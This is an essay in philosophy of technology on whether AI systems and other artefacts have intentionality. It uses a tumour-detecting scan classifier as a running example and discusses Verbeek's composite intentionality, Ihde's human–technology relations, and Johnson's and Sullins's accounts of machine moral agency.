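# Technological Intentionality in AI Systems, and How Human and Machine Intentionality Combine

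## What intentionality means and what is being asked

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. For example, a person's belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg isn't about anything (Dennett and Haugeland, *Intentionality*, 1987). Philosophers have mostly attributed intentionality only to minds and to the words and pictures that minds produce. In recent decades, some philosophers of technology have also attributed it to artefacts, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Their critics reply that this credits machines with a human trait, or uses a grand term for the fact that machines have functions.

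Suppose a hospital runs its chest scans through an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes. On one scan the program draws a box round a faint shadow in the left lung and prints "tumour, 0.91" beside it. A radiologist who had overlooked the shadow looks again. People will naturally say that the program was looking for tumours, that it drew her attention to one, or that the box is about the tumour. These phrases attribute different things to the program, and you can accept the second and reject the other two. In what sense, if any, is the program directed at a tumour?

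The answer matters for ethics. Redaelli (2024) observes in *Dall'intenzionalità alla preterintenzionalità* that philosophers have kept technical objects out of ethics largely because such objects lack intentionality, which the tradition ties to autonomy and responsibility.

### Brentano, Husserl and the arrow

The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who in 1874 described every mental phenomenon as having a "direction toward an object". A judgment affirms or denies something, and love is love for something. Brentano added that only mental phenomena have this feature. If he was right, a classifier without a mind is not directed at anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intentionality* explains that physicalists cannot accept his claim that no physical phenomenon has intentionality, because they hold that minds are themselves physical. But even if physical things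 with minds have intentionality, it does not follow that a mindless thing can have it.

Brentano also noticed that the object of a mental state need not exist. Nobody can kiss a person who does not exist, but readers have loved Anna Karenina, and a patient can dread a tumour that is not there. This is a problem for any simple account of the classifier. If the shadow turns out to be an old scar, the causal chain ran from the scar to the box on the screen and included no tumour. If the box is still about a tumour, something other than that chain must make it so.

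Edmund Husserl, Brentano's student and the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of how things appear in experience), made intentionality a feature of consciousness. In *Cartesian Meditations* (1931) he defined it as the property of consciousness "to be consciousness of something". Perceiving a house and remembering it are both "of" the house, in different ways. The entry *Edmund Husserl* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his distinction between the *matter* of an experience, which fixes what the experience is about and as what, and its *quality*, which makes it a doubt or a hope, for example. If the radiologist first doubts and then believes that the shadow is a tumour, the quality of her experience changes but its matter stays the same. If she had taken the same shadow for a scar, the matter would have been different. The classifier's output depends on a pattern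 of grey values that a tumour happened to cause. Whether the classifier is directed at a tumour depends largely on a further question, whether anything in it takes that pattern *as* a tumour.

An intention, in the everyday sense, is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides action. Intentionality is much broader, since beliefs and fears have it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* gives two examples: Jack intended to score when he kicked the ball, and Jack "intended the bird as a blue jay". The first reports a plan. The second uses the verb in Husserl's sense and means that Jack saw the bird, or thought of it, as a blue jay. Intentions do have intentionality, because an intention to score is about scoring. They differ from beliefs in that a false belief needs correcting, whereas an unfulfilled intention calls for a change in the world.

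Phenomenologists often picture intentionality as an arrow from a subject to something in the world. The image fits the word's Latin root, *tendere*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with a mental bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. For Husserl, the arrow starts in consciousness, and a conscious state's direction comes from within, not from an outside cause. Anyone who attributes intentionality to a classifier without believing it conscious therefore has to say where the arrow starts. Don Ihde, the founder of postphenomenology, and his successor Peter-Paul Verbeek keep the human being as the starting point and study how a technology changes the arrow's path. Verbeek also credits some technologies with a directedness of their own.

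### How the classifier comes to mark a shadow

Developers build such a program by machine learning. They begin with a formula that turns a patch of a scan, represented as a grid of brightness values, into a number *p* between 0 and 1. The formula contains adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, often millions of them. These start out more or less random, so *p* is useless at first. The developers then gather *data*, perhaps a hundred thousand patches that radiologists have labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", and choose an *objective*, a rule that scores each output against its label. A common rule gives a penalty of −log *p* for a patch labelled "tumour" and −log(1 − *p*) for any other. On a tumour patch, an output of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gets about 2.3. Software calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average penalty, shifts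 each one a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with more patches until the penalty on patches held back for testing stops falling. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the hospital decides how high *p* must be before the program draws a box.

Training adjusts the parameters only to match the labels, and nobody specifies what a tumour looks like. If most of the tumour patches came from one make of scanner, parameters that respond to that scanner's grain would also reduce the training error, and the program would still print "tumour" beside its boxes. The printed word is therefore weak evidence of which image features determined the score.

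### Four senses of "technological intentionality"

Writers who attribute intentionality to technologies mean different things by it. Redaelli finds three meanings in the debate about the moral status of AI. Deborah Johnson means *function*, in that a computer system produces certain outputs for certain inputs, even when programmers did not specify each pairing, and so serves the purposes of the people who design and use it. Verbeek means *directedness*, the role technologies play in directing what people do and experience. John Sullins means an *intention* to act. A fourth meaning is *aboutness*, as defined by Dennett and Haugeland, which is what philosophers of mind usually mean by intentionality.

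| Sense | What it claims of an artefact | What would have to be true of the scan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Directedness | It selects and presents some aspects of the world, and so steers what people perceive and do | Its boxes change where the radiologist looks or what she does next |
| Function | It turns inputs into outputs for a purpose that people gave it | Developers built it, and the hospital runs it, to pick out tumours |
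| Aboutness | Some state of it stands for something, and can get that thing wrong | A high *p* represents a tumour, as opposed to a scar or a scanner's grain, so that a high *p* for a scar is an error |
| Intention | It has a commitment to bring something about, and the commitment guides what it does | It is committed to a result, such as the discovery of the tumour, and would act differently if its usual route to that result failed |

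The classifier satisfies the conditions for function and, so long as the radiologist heeds the boxes, for directedness, but so does a reading lamp, which has a purpose and steers the eye. The classifier seems clearly to fail the condition for intention, because it calculates *p* from grey values and stops, and nothing in it would change if the radiologist ignored every box for a year. Sullins, in Redaelli's account, requires less than a commitment, only that a robot's behaviour be complex enough to push people into talk of its "intention" to do good or harm. Even by that looser standard, a box on a scan gives people little reason to talk of intention, though systems that carry out long tasks by themselves may be different.

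Using the same word makes it easy to confuse a sense of intentionality that plainly applies to AI systems with one that does not. Redaelli, who is sympathetic to Verbeek, concedes that talk of technological intentionality encourages the misunderstanding that intelligent systems have human-like intentions to act. Showing that the classifier can steer a radiologist's gaze does not show that it was trying to achieve anything.

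That leaves aboutness, where the verdict on the classifier depends on a further distinction.

### Original and derived intentionality

The word "tumour" in a radiologist's typed letter is about a growth in the body only because English speakers use it that way. This is *derived* intentionality, which a thing gets from its makers or users. *Original* intentionality does not depend on anyone else's interpretation or purpose. The standard candidate for it is a thought, such as the radiologist's own thought that her patient has a tumour. In John Searle's general theory, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the meaning of language rests on an intrinsic intentionality of the mind and brain, which is biologically more basic.

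On this view, a machine has no more intentionality of its own than the letter does. Dennett and Haugeland imagine an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. Any aboutness in the answers would be a by-product of people's use of the device, even if a naive user might suppose there was somebody in there. Dennett and Haugeland present this reasoning to question it, and remark that it is persuasive but not really an argument.

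Their more probing example is a soft-drink machine. An American machine contains a detector that enters a certain physical state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Some metal slugs also produce Q, and everyone calls those cases mistakes. For some years, Panama's quarter-balboa was struck from the same stock as the American quarter, and standard machines could not tell the two apart. If the machine were shipped to Panama in those years, its detector would work exactly as before, but the quarter-balboa would be the right coin and the American quarter would be the slug. The owners' purposes, rather than anything inside the machine, determine which coin Q is about.

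The scan classifier seems to be in the same position. If *p* is also high for old scars, and a second clinic buys the program to find scars, then the same high value for the same shadow is a false alarm at the first clinic and a success at the second. Someone who wants to claim more for the classifier can point to its training, because the labelled tumours shaped its parameters, and that history is the same at both clinics. Whether such a history can determine what a state is about depends on one's theory of content, which explains what makes a state represent one thing and not another.

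Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, arguing that human minds derive their own intentionality from natural selection. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his discussion does not establish, for the contents of thoughts, either that humans have only derived intentionality or that the distinction is empty. Even if Dennett's argument works, it shows only that human thought lacks a special status it seemed to have, and whether the classifier represents tumours at all still has to be shown.

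### Language models and the two questions

Much of the recent dispute concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Here too developers fit parameters to data, but the data are text split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the objective penalizes it more the less probability it gave to the actual next token. To produce text, the model computes these probabilities for the passage so far, the software picks a token, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats with that token added. After "The scan shows a", for example, "shadow" would be fairly probable and "giraffe" very improbable. Developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, or on automatic checks of whether the answers are correct.

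The first question is whether any of the four senses applies to these AI systems and, where the sense is aboutness, whether the aboutness is original or derived. That distinction is harder to apply to a language model than to a classifier, whose makers chose the word "tumour" in advance, because a language model can produce a sentence about a tumour that no person ever wrote or meant. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even novel text may inherit its meaning from the human text behind it, although they then raise a difficulty for that view. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs have no literal meaning because literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions that the models cannot plausibly have. Their argument makes aboutness in language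 depend on intention, so the four senses, though distinct, need not be independent. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) instead judges the models by theories of linguistic content rather than mental content. Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, proposes a middle position in which the models have a derived intentionality that, unlike that of words on a page, is productive and sensitive to context, but lack the original kind because nobody can hold a model answerable for what it asserts.

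The second question is whether intentionality can belong to people and machines together. In the hospital, the discovery took both the radiologist and the program, since she had passed over the shadow and the program alone would have left only a number on a screen. On one description, the radiologist's own directedness reached the tumour through a tool, as it might through a magnifying glass. On another, the program contributed a directedness of its own and hers was added to it, which is roughly what Verbeek calls composite intentionality. *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Redaelli, 2022) extends that idea to responsibility. *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) discusses writing and other creative work with generative AI, and coins the word "midtended" for a process that may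 be a hybrid of the human and the artificial.

The answer to one question limits the answers to the other. The magnifying-glass description requires only that the program work, so someone who denies machines intentionality in every sense can accept it. A composite also requires a contribution from the program, and so presupposes that the program has at least directedness. Redaelli (2025) argues in *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence* that the behaviour of generative systems is increasingly hard to trace back to the intentions of their developers and users. If that is right, a description that mentions only human purposes is incomplete, though whether "intentionality" is the right word for what is missing remains open.

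## How instruments direct perception and action

Philosophers attributed intentionality to artefacts such as thermometers, speed bumps and hospital scanners long before the current dispute about AI. Most of these devices compute little or nothing, so they are a good test of how far the case for attributing intentionality to them depends only on their role in human life. Don Ihde started from perception and distinguished several ways a device can enter the relation between a person and the world.

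### Ihde's four relations

Ihde wrote each kind of relation as a short formula. Wellner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits* (2024) explains that the arrow stands for intentionality, and that brackets either join two things that work as one unit or mark something that has receded into the background. The formulas below follow FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course page from the University of Twente.

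| Relation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | A biologist looks through a microscope at a cell |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | Someone reads a thermometer to learn how cold it is outside |
| Alterity | human → technology (world) | A customer withdraws money from a cash machine |
| Background | human (technology / world) | An air conditioner hums while people talk |

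In an embodiment relation, the user stops noticing the device, which works like an extension of the body. In a hermeneutic relation, the user has to interpret what the device shows, as when someone reads the temperature on a thermometer instead of feeling the cold. In an alterity relation, the person deals with the device itself, almost as with another party. In a background relation, nobody attends to the device, although it alters the conditions in which people perceive and act.

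The same object can appear in more than one row. Postphenomenologists usually treat spectacles as embodied, but Wellner lists them among background technologies because the wearer forgets them as long as they work. Ihde used the term *multistability* for the idea that a technology has no fixed identity apart from its use. FutureLearn's examples are the typewriter and the telephone, which inventors first developed for blind people and people who were hard of hearing. A radiologist who interprets a classifier's boxes has a hermeneutic relation to it. If she typed questions about the scan to a chatbot, her relation to the chatbot would be closer to an alterity relation.

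Every arrow in these formulas starts from the human being. Although Ihde wrote that technologies may occupy the "of" in "consciousness of", a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes this to mean that technology works like an adverb, modifying how people experience things as well as what they experience. On that reading, the biologist is still the one who sees, and the microscope changes how she sees.

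In one of Ihde's examples, two friends talk in a café and one of them records the conversation. While they talk, they barely notice the coffee machine or the next table, because they attend to the sounds that mean something to them. On the recording, the background noise is much louder than they remember. Ihde concluded that the recorder's intentionality for sound differs from a human listener's.

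Intentionality here means directedness, but it's odd to say that the recorder selects the coffee machine. A microphone turns variations in air pressure into an electrical signal, within the range of frequencies it can register, and doesn't rank a voice above a clatter. The friends did most of the selecting in the café. The example shows that a device can present a scene differently from the way a person hears it, and that the difference comes from how the device works. It gives no reason to think that the recorder takes the noise *as* noise or as anything else.

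### Latour's speed bump

Verbeek drew on Bruno Latour, the French theorist who developed *actor-network theory* with Michel Callon, to explain how artefacts direct action. Latour and Madeleine Akrich called the behaviour that an artefact prescribes its *script*, by analogy with a film script, which sets out who does what and when. Latour worded the script of a speed bump as "slow down before reaching me". The road authority has delegated to the bump a task that it might have given to a police officer. *Morality in Design* (Verbeek 2008) adds the supermarket trolley with a coin lock, which encourages shoppers to return it, and a newer kind whose wheels lock when someone pushes it out of the permitted area.

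Actor-network theory is *symmetrical*, which means that it describes people and things in the same terms and does not assume that only people act. A speed bump therefore counts as an actor in traffic. Verbeek agrees with Latour that artefacts play an active role and that the world should not be divided into active subjects and passive objects, but he doesn't accept the symmetry. He keeps people and things distinct and is interested in how they interact. Redaelli reports that Verbeek also thinks Latour describes networks from the outside and so misses how a technology shapes a person's access to reality, which Ihde describes from within experience.

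In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* (2012), a symposium on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology* (2011), Evan Selinger stresses that neither Latour nor Verbeek thinks objects with scripts literally speak. He also recounts Verbeek's thought experiment about a plastic cup, whose script is "Throw me away" where people regard plastic as worthless but might be "Save me" where they prize it. So a script depends on the culture around the artefact as well as on its shape. An artefact can also have a script without having an intention. A speed bump has no purpose of its own, and it slows an ambulance just as it slows a reckless driver, even though this may frustrate the road authority's purpose.

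### Verbeek's argument

*Moralizing Technology* combines these two approaches. Verbeek wants to bring artefacts within ethics by showing that they have a share in intentionality. With the help of Redaelli's account, we can set the argument out as follows:

1. Nobody can form an intention to act without being directed at reality and interpreting it.
2. Technologies help to shape how people are directed at reality.
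3. The ways in which they do so reduce neither to the intentions of designers nor to those of users.
4. Therefore intentionality belongs partly to technologies.

It is hard to deny that intention depends on directedness, since a doctor can't plan to remove a growth that she has neither noticed nor imagined. But directedness doesn't depend on intention, so an artefact with directedness would not necessarily have intentions. Martin Peterson, one of the critics in Selinger's symposium, complains that Verbeek says these two meanings of intentionality "augment each other" but never explains how. Verbeek answers that his central claim is only that technologies help to shape moral intentions by mediating how people are directed at reality. That claim is about where human intentions come from, and it doesn't attribute intentions to the artefact.

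In *Morality in Design* he had argued, more boldly, that artefacts have intentions in the literal sense of the Latin *intendere*, "to direct", even though they lack consciousness and can't act deliberately.

That argument is insufficient, because a riverbank also directs the water and the people walking beside it. Nor does a word's origin determine what we now attribute to a thing when we use the word.

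### What an ultrasound scan shows and does

Verbeek uses obstetric ultrasound as his main evidence for the claim that technologies shape how people are directed at reality. *Fetal culture* describes how the scanner works. A probe sends sound into the body, and tissues of different density return echoes of different strength. The probe converts these echoes into electrical pulses, which the machine uses to calculate the brightness of each pixel on the screen. The scanner thus responds to one property of the body, how it reflects sound, and presents it as an image.

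Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, argues that ultrasound encourages parents to see the fetus as a separate person, where they might otherwise have seen a part of the mother's pregnancy. The image shows the fetus without the mother's body, as if it were floating in space, and enlarges it, so that a fetus a few centimetres long can look as big as a newborn baby. If the scan reveals the sex, the parents can also already call the child by its name.

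The scan also makes the fetus a possible patient. Software helps the practitioner measure it, including the thickness of a fold at the back of the neck. This measurement, usually combined with a blood test, gives an estimate of the risk of Down's syndrome. The parents, who came to see their child, now have this risk to consider. The condition might otherwise have been a misfortune discovered at birth, but it becomes a form of suffering that somebody could prevent.

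Prenatal ultrasound presents parents with a series of choices. Verbeek wrote in 2008 that Dutch clinics offered every pregnant couple a scan between the 10th and 12th weeks and another at 20 weeks. Parents had to decide whether to have the fetus's neck fold measured to estimate the risk of Down syndrome. If the risk was high, they could ask for amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. This test gives certainty, but by Verbeek's figure it causes a miscarriage in about 1 case in 250. If it confirmed the syndrome, they had to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Where nearly everyone accepts the scan, refusing it is also a deliberate choice. Verbeek remarks that even parents who wanted only a due date would find it hard not to study the practitioner's face for signs of a problem.

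An ultrasound scan can encourage abortion by revealing a defect, or discourage it by strengthening the parents' bond with the child. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* likewise notes that ultrasound makes decisions based on fetal characteristics possible, and that opponents of abortion have long used it in their politics. The evidence that ultrasound puts parents in a position to decide is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it steers them toward a particular decision. As evidence of steering, Verbeek cites a newspaper and says that the 20-week scan "appears to" have increased abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip.

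The choice parents face arises from the scanner together with a screening programme, a law and a set of expectations about responsible parents. Verbeek explains that the second scan takes place at 20 weeks partly because Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week. In a country that forbids abortion, the same machine would produce the same images, but parents would not face the same decision. This fits Verbeek's view that technologies have their effects only within relations. It also makes it harder to assign a portion of the resulting intentionality to the machine.

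### Effects that nobody intended

Verbeek argues that an artefact's effects on people's directedness do not all come from its designers and users. If they did, the artefact would have only what John Searle calls derived intentionality. Verbeek therefore gives examples of effects that nobody planned. The designers of the mobile phone did not mean to change youth culture, but young people began to make fewer appointments once they could call each other at any moment. He also says that ultrasound changed abortion practices, although nobody developed it for that purpose.

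Another of his examples is weaker. The first cars went at about 15 kilometres an hour, and some people used them for their health because they believed the "thin air" at that speed was good for the lungs. The designers may not have foreseen this use, but the users had that purpose in mind, so it still came from human intentions.

The better examples show that human intentions can't fully explain what a technology does. This doesn't by itself answer Searle, because whether intentionality is derived depends on where a thing's content comes from, not on what the thing causes. A letter announcing a wedding may start a family quarrel that its writer never foresaw, but its words still get their meaning from people. Similarly, ultrasound can have social consequences that nobody planned without the scanner having any original intentionality. Verbeek has shown that the effects of artefacts are partly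 independent of human intentions, but he treats this as though it showed that their intentionality is partly independent too.

Ibo van de Poel, another contributor to Selinger's symposium, objects that even if the parents and the scanner together are directed at the fetus in a way that neither could be alone, it doesn't follow that the scanner has intentionality. He argues that parts need not share the properties of the whole, just as his leg can't think although he can.

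### "Strictly speaking"

An earlier passage by Verbeek sounds like agreement with van de Poel. After arguing in *Morality in Design* that it seems plausible to attribute a form of intentionality to artefacts, he adds on the next page: "Strictly speaking, then, there is no such thing as 'technological intentionality'". He explains that intentionality is always spread over the human and nonhuman elements of a relation and arises in their association.

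This is hard to reconcile with everything else Verbeek says. The same sentence later mentions "nonhuman intentions", which reintroduces what its opening words removed. In *Moralizing Technology*, as Peterson and van de Poel quote it, technologies "have" the nonhuman part of intentionality, and people and technologies share equally in intentionality. Elsewhere in the book, Verbeek denies that technologies are fully fledged moral agents. In his reply to van de Poel, he says that having a share in moral agency doesn't make a thing a moral agent. He takes a more clearly relational view in a later, longer reply, where he describes intentionality as the result of an interplay between human and nonhuman entities, not as a property that both can possess.

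One way to make most of these statements consistent is to treat an artefact's directedness as real but dependent on people. A ten-pound note has its value only within an economy, but the value still belongs to the note. Likewise, a scanner might be directed at a fetus only while people use it to look at one. Verbeek's view is close to this, since he writes that the material form of intentionality can't exist without human intentionalities to support it. But intentionality that depends on people in this way begins to look like the derived kind, which he wanted to avoid. He can reply that an artefact's intentionality can depend on people without being reducible to their intentions, and this is true of its effects. Even so, the dependence is inconsistent with the claim that people and artefacts "share equally" in intentionality, because parents can think about their child without a scanner,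 while a scanner without people is directed at nothing.

The purely relational reading has a different problem. Verbeek's notion of composite intentionality requires adding a technology's directedness to a person's, but if only the whole has intentionality, the technology has no separate directedness to add.

### Could causal language do the same work?

Many critics would accept all of Verbeek's observations but drop the word "intentionality". A coffee filter lets water through and holds back the grounds, and a wall makes people walk around it. We can describe this selection and influence in causal terms without using that word, and these critics would ask why a scanner should be different.

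Verbeek attributes intentionality to binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners because they help to shape new experiences, by giving people new access to reality or a new context for experience. Peterson objects that the Matterhorn does the same for anyone who climbs it. He copies Verbeek's passage with "mountains" in place of "technologies", and it reads just as well. Since nobody thinks that the Matterhorn has a morally relevant form of intentionality, he concludes that Verbeek's criterion is too weak. He allows that artefacts might have some thin kind of "directedness toward reality", if someone could explain what that means.

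Peterson agrees that artefacts differ from the Matterhorn in that people make them for purposes and use them, but he points out that Verbeek's criterion doesn't mention this difference. He also denies that artefacts acquire intentions from their makers, writing that "an intention is no infectious disease". Verbeek could hardly rely on the makers' purposes anyway, since he has argued that what matters about technologies goes beyond those purposes.

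Van de Poel compares artefacts to laws and social structures, which also shape what people do, and not merely by physical causation. We evaluate laws and social structures morally without calling them moral agents. Brey (2014) develops a similar idea in *structural ethics*, a theory in which artefacts have important moral roles but only human beings are moral agents. On either view, someone can take the effects of ultrasound on parents as seriously as Verbeek does and still deny that the scanner has intentionality.

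Verbeek objects to Peterson calling directedness a "weak" form of intentionality, since directedness is the central concept of phenomenology. He is right about its importance there, but phenomenologists applied the concept to human beings, and Peterson disputes its transfer to artefacts. Verbeek also says that his critics assume a radical separation of active humans from inert things, and that asking whether things can be agents makes sense only on that assumption. But their objection doesn't depend on this separation, because a critic can agree that scanners change what parents see and decide and still ask what is gained by calling the change intentionality.

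His practical answer is that designers who recognise the active role of technologies can anticipate their effects and take responsibility for them. In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, Verbeek (2013) asks designers to consider where a technology acts on people (physically, through information, or through their surroundings), and how forcefully and visibly it does so. For example, a speed bump compels drivers to slow down, while a fuel gauge that reports consumption only persuades them to drive economically. These categories do not show that the word is needed, however, because a designer could use all of them without supposing that a speed bump is directed at anything.

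Postphenomenologists could give a better reply. A description of the scan purely in terms of echoes, pixels and behaviour would leave out its most important effect, which is that parents come to see the fetus *as* a person or *as* a patient. We need the language of intentionality to describe that change, because it is a change in how something appears to someone. This is a good reason to reject a purely mechanical account of mediation. But the language describes the parents' experience, and something can change a person's intentionality without having any itself, as a knock on the head can.

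Unlike the Matterhorn, the scanner produces an image that people read as an image of the fetus, and that image can be wrong, as when an echo creates the appearance of a defect that isn't there. A mountain face may mislead a climber, but it doesn't misrepresent anything. Peterson's substitution hides this difference, which is one of aboutness. So far the scanner's aboutness looks derived, because people built the machine to make such images and learned how to read them. The difference also applies only to devices that represent something, which includes thermometers but not binoculars or air conditioners, Verbeek's other two examples.

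## Computer systems as bearers of their makers' purposes

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, bases her account of computers on the difference between artefacts, which people make for a purpose, and natural objects such as the Matterhorn. She argues that computer systems have intentionality because of how people made them. This makes them *moral entities*, things that belong within ethics, but not *moral agents*, which act freely and for reasons.

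### Poised to behave

Johnson ties a system's intentionality to its function, which she models on a mathematical function. A search engine's results depend on the words a user types and on how the designers built the system. The designers have left it "poised" to respond to inputs in certain ways.

A stick is poised in this sense too, since it will hit a rock if someone swings it the right way. Johnson accepts this but denies that the stick has intentionality, because nobody designed it to behave as it does. The system's intentionality therefore comes from the purposes of the people who gave it its mathematical function, not from the function itself. This is why Redaelli groups it with what Searle calls derived intentionality.

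Johnson puts a lot of weight on design. In Johnson's view, natural objects behave from necessity and fall outside morality, whereas a computer system behaves as it does because people chose to make it that way. Brey, in his structural ethics, also denies that artefacts are agents, but he counts any component of a network with moral implications as a "moral factor". He includes natural objects, so a loose boulder above a road could be a moral factor.

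Her case against moral agency starts from five conditions from action theory. An agent must have mental states, including an "intending to act". The agent must do something outwardly, and its inner states must cause that behaviour. The behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. She thinks computers can meet all of these conditions except the first. In the hospital, for example, changes inside the computer cause a box to appear on the screen, and the box can affect a patient's treatment.

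To explain the missing condition, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary, but only John shoots her. Johnson attributes the difference to John's intending to act, which came from his freedom. Some people reply that certain computer systems are non-deterministic too. She answers that we cannot know whether their indeterminism resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. This is a reason to leave the question open, yet she concludes that computers "can never be" autonomous moral agents. Her account of function avoids this problem, because a system can have a function whether or not it could ever be free.

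### The triad in the hospital

Whenever a computer system behaves, Johnson finds a "triad of intentionality" at work, made up of the designer's, the system's and the user's. The scan classifier from the opening example shows how the three fit together:

1. The developers intend to make a program that picks out tumours. They choose the labelled patches, the formula and the penalty, and training leaves the program poised to turn a scan into a value of *p*.
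2. The hospital buys the program for its own purposes and decides how high *p* must be before a box appears.
3. The radiologist opens a scan in order to examine a patient. Her input activates the program's intentionality, which Johnson describes as latent until somebody uses the system.
4. The program draws a box, and the radiologist looks again and finds the shadow.

Johnson would treat the discovery as the radiologist's action, with the program and, through it, the developers' work forming part of that action. She compares an artefact in use to a prosthetic. Only the people have mental states, but the program has an effect that the radiologist did not achieve alone.

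The triad is also meant to explain harm that nobody intended. Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She argues that it would be a mistake to regard the explosion as morally neutral, like a natural event.

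Suppose the classifier marks healthy lungs because its parameters respond to the grain in images from one make of scanner. The landmine is an imperfect analogy for this case, because it exploded under any sufficient weight, as its designers wanted, whereas nobody wanted the classifier to respond to grain.

But "function" can mean either what a program computes or what it is for. The two coincide in a landmine, which does what its makers built it to do. The faulty classifier is for finding tumours, but it computes a number that rises with grain. Its boxes are errors only because of its purpose, which depends on people, as the soft-drink machine's does. Johnson's triad can therefore explain why the boxes are wrong, but only by appealing to the people in it.

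### Does learning change anything?

Johnson considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each. The program records which techniques worked on which kinds of machine, so it breaks into later machines more efficiently. After a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it breaks in. Johnson says this makes no difference to the triad: "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." The designer and the user have engaged in "risky behavior" by starting something whose consequences they could not foresee.

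This is persuasive as a claim about blame. Someone who releases such a program can hardly excuse himself by saying he didn't know which technique it would use. But it doesn't show that everything the program does carries its makers' purposes. A landowner who releases rabbits on an island also takes a risk, and he may deserve blame when they eat his neighbours' crops, but the rabbits aren't carrying out his intentions.

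Johnson could answer that the program, unlike the rabbits, learns in a way that somebody designed. That is true, but the makers design only the learning procedure. The rule it produces also depends on the data, and the makers may neither intend nor know that rule.

Redaelli objects that "risk" is the wrong word when developers want results they cannot predict, as the makers of image generators do. This is one of his reasons for preferring his own term, preter-intentionality. But the example supports Johnson's view as much as it counts against it. Someone who builds a machine to produce surprising pictures gets what he intended when it surprises him, just as someone who shuffles a pack of cards intends an order that he doesn't choose. His intention explains why the machine produces a surprising picture, but not why the picture contains a particular thing, such as a heron.

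### Gunkel's criticism

The philosopher David Gunkel, whom Redaelli quotes, thinks Johnson has changed less than she claims. In his view, the triad is a more complicated version of *instrumentalism*, the view that technologies are only tools and that moral questions concern the people who use them. He thinks it still preserves the idea that humans are exceptional, since they remain the only legitimate moral agents.

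He is right about Johnson's conclusion, but her position differs from ordinary instrumentalism. An instrumentalist can call a landmine neutral and blame only whoever laid it, whereas Johnson says landmines are "far from neutral" and wants moral evaluation to cover the mine and its designers as well as its users. Redaelli also finds her too centred on human beings, but thinks it goes too far to reduce her view to a more complex instrumentalism.

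The fact that Johnson's theory makes human beings exceptional is also not an objection by itself. If moral agency requires something that only people have, people are exceptional in that respect. Gunkel would have to show that the requirement is wrong or that machines meet it. In a review of Gunkel's book *The Machine Question*, Allen complains that the machine, as Gunkel conceives it, always escapes attempts to say what falls inside or outside moral consideration. Gunkel accepts that this will frustrate many readers and suggests that ethics is like that. He may be right, but that gives us little reason to give up Johnson's requirement.

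In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä also support Johnson's position, but without relying on her mysterious freedom. They argue that even a robot with every capacity usually required for moral agency would lack autonomy, and so responsibility, because of its history as a product of engineering. Upbringing and culture shape people too, so a defender of the argument has to explain why engineering undermines autonomy when education does not. One possible answer is that parents influence a child who already has wants of her own, whereas engineers can decide what a robot will pursue before it exists.

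In later work Johnson describes computer systems as *surrogate agents*, which act on behalf of others. Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, observe that the debate has generally presumed that moral agents are individuals acting from a first-person point of view. A surrogate is closer to a solicitor acting for a client. This comparison fits systems that work unsupervised for long periods better than the earlier one with a prosthetic, because a solicitor, unlike an artificial leg, has some discretion. But a solicitor also understands what her client wants and can refuse to do it. If Johnson means that a computer system is a surrogate without any such understanding, the new term adds only independence to the old account, and the system's intentionality is still derived.

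### Sullins and behaviour that looks deliberate

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) goes further and counts a robot as a moral agent if, "from a reasonable level of abstraction", it is autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility.

Sullins sets modest standards for autonomy and intentionality in robots. A robot is autonomous if no other agent or user directly controls it, which excludes a remotely piloted drone. Its behaviour is intentional if the behaviour is so complex that we have to speak of an "intention", even if that intention isn't real in any philosophically rigorous sense. He defends this by saying that nobody can prove humans have intentionality in the strongest sense either.

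Sullins compares robots with guide dogs. A trainer prepares the dog for a blind person who will depend on it, much as a programmer prepares a robot for its user. We praise both the trainer and the dog for the dog's good work. He thinks some robots are already more like a guide dog than a hammer, although he concedes that none is as cognitively capable as a dog.

That concession weakens the comparison. A dog probably has some sort of consciousness, as Sullins says, and it plainly wants things, so we have reasons besides the complexity of its behaviour to credit it with intentions. Mark Coeckelbergh, in a passage Redaelli quotes, raises the related doubt that such arguments may confuse doing something morally relevant with being a moral agent. For example, a rescue dog can save a life without being responsible for whether it does.

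Sullins's argument from proof doesn't help much either. We may be unable to prove that other people have intentions, but we have excellent evidence that they do, beginning with our own case. The lack of proof for both people and machines doesn't mean the evidence is equally strong for both.

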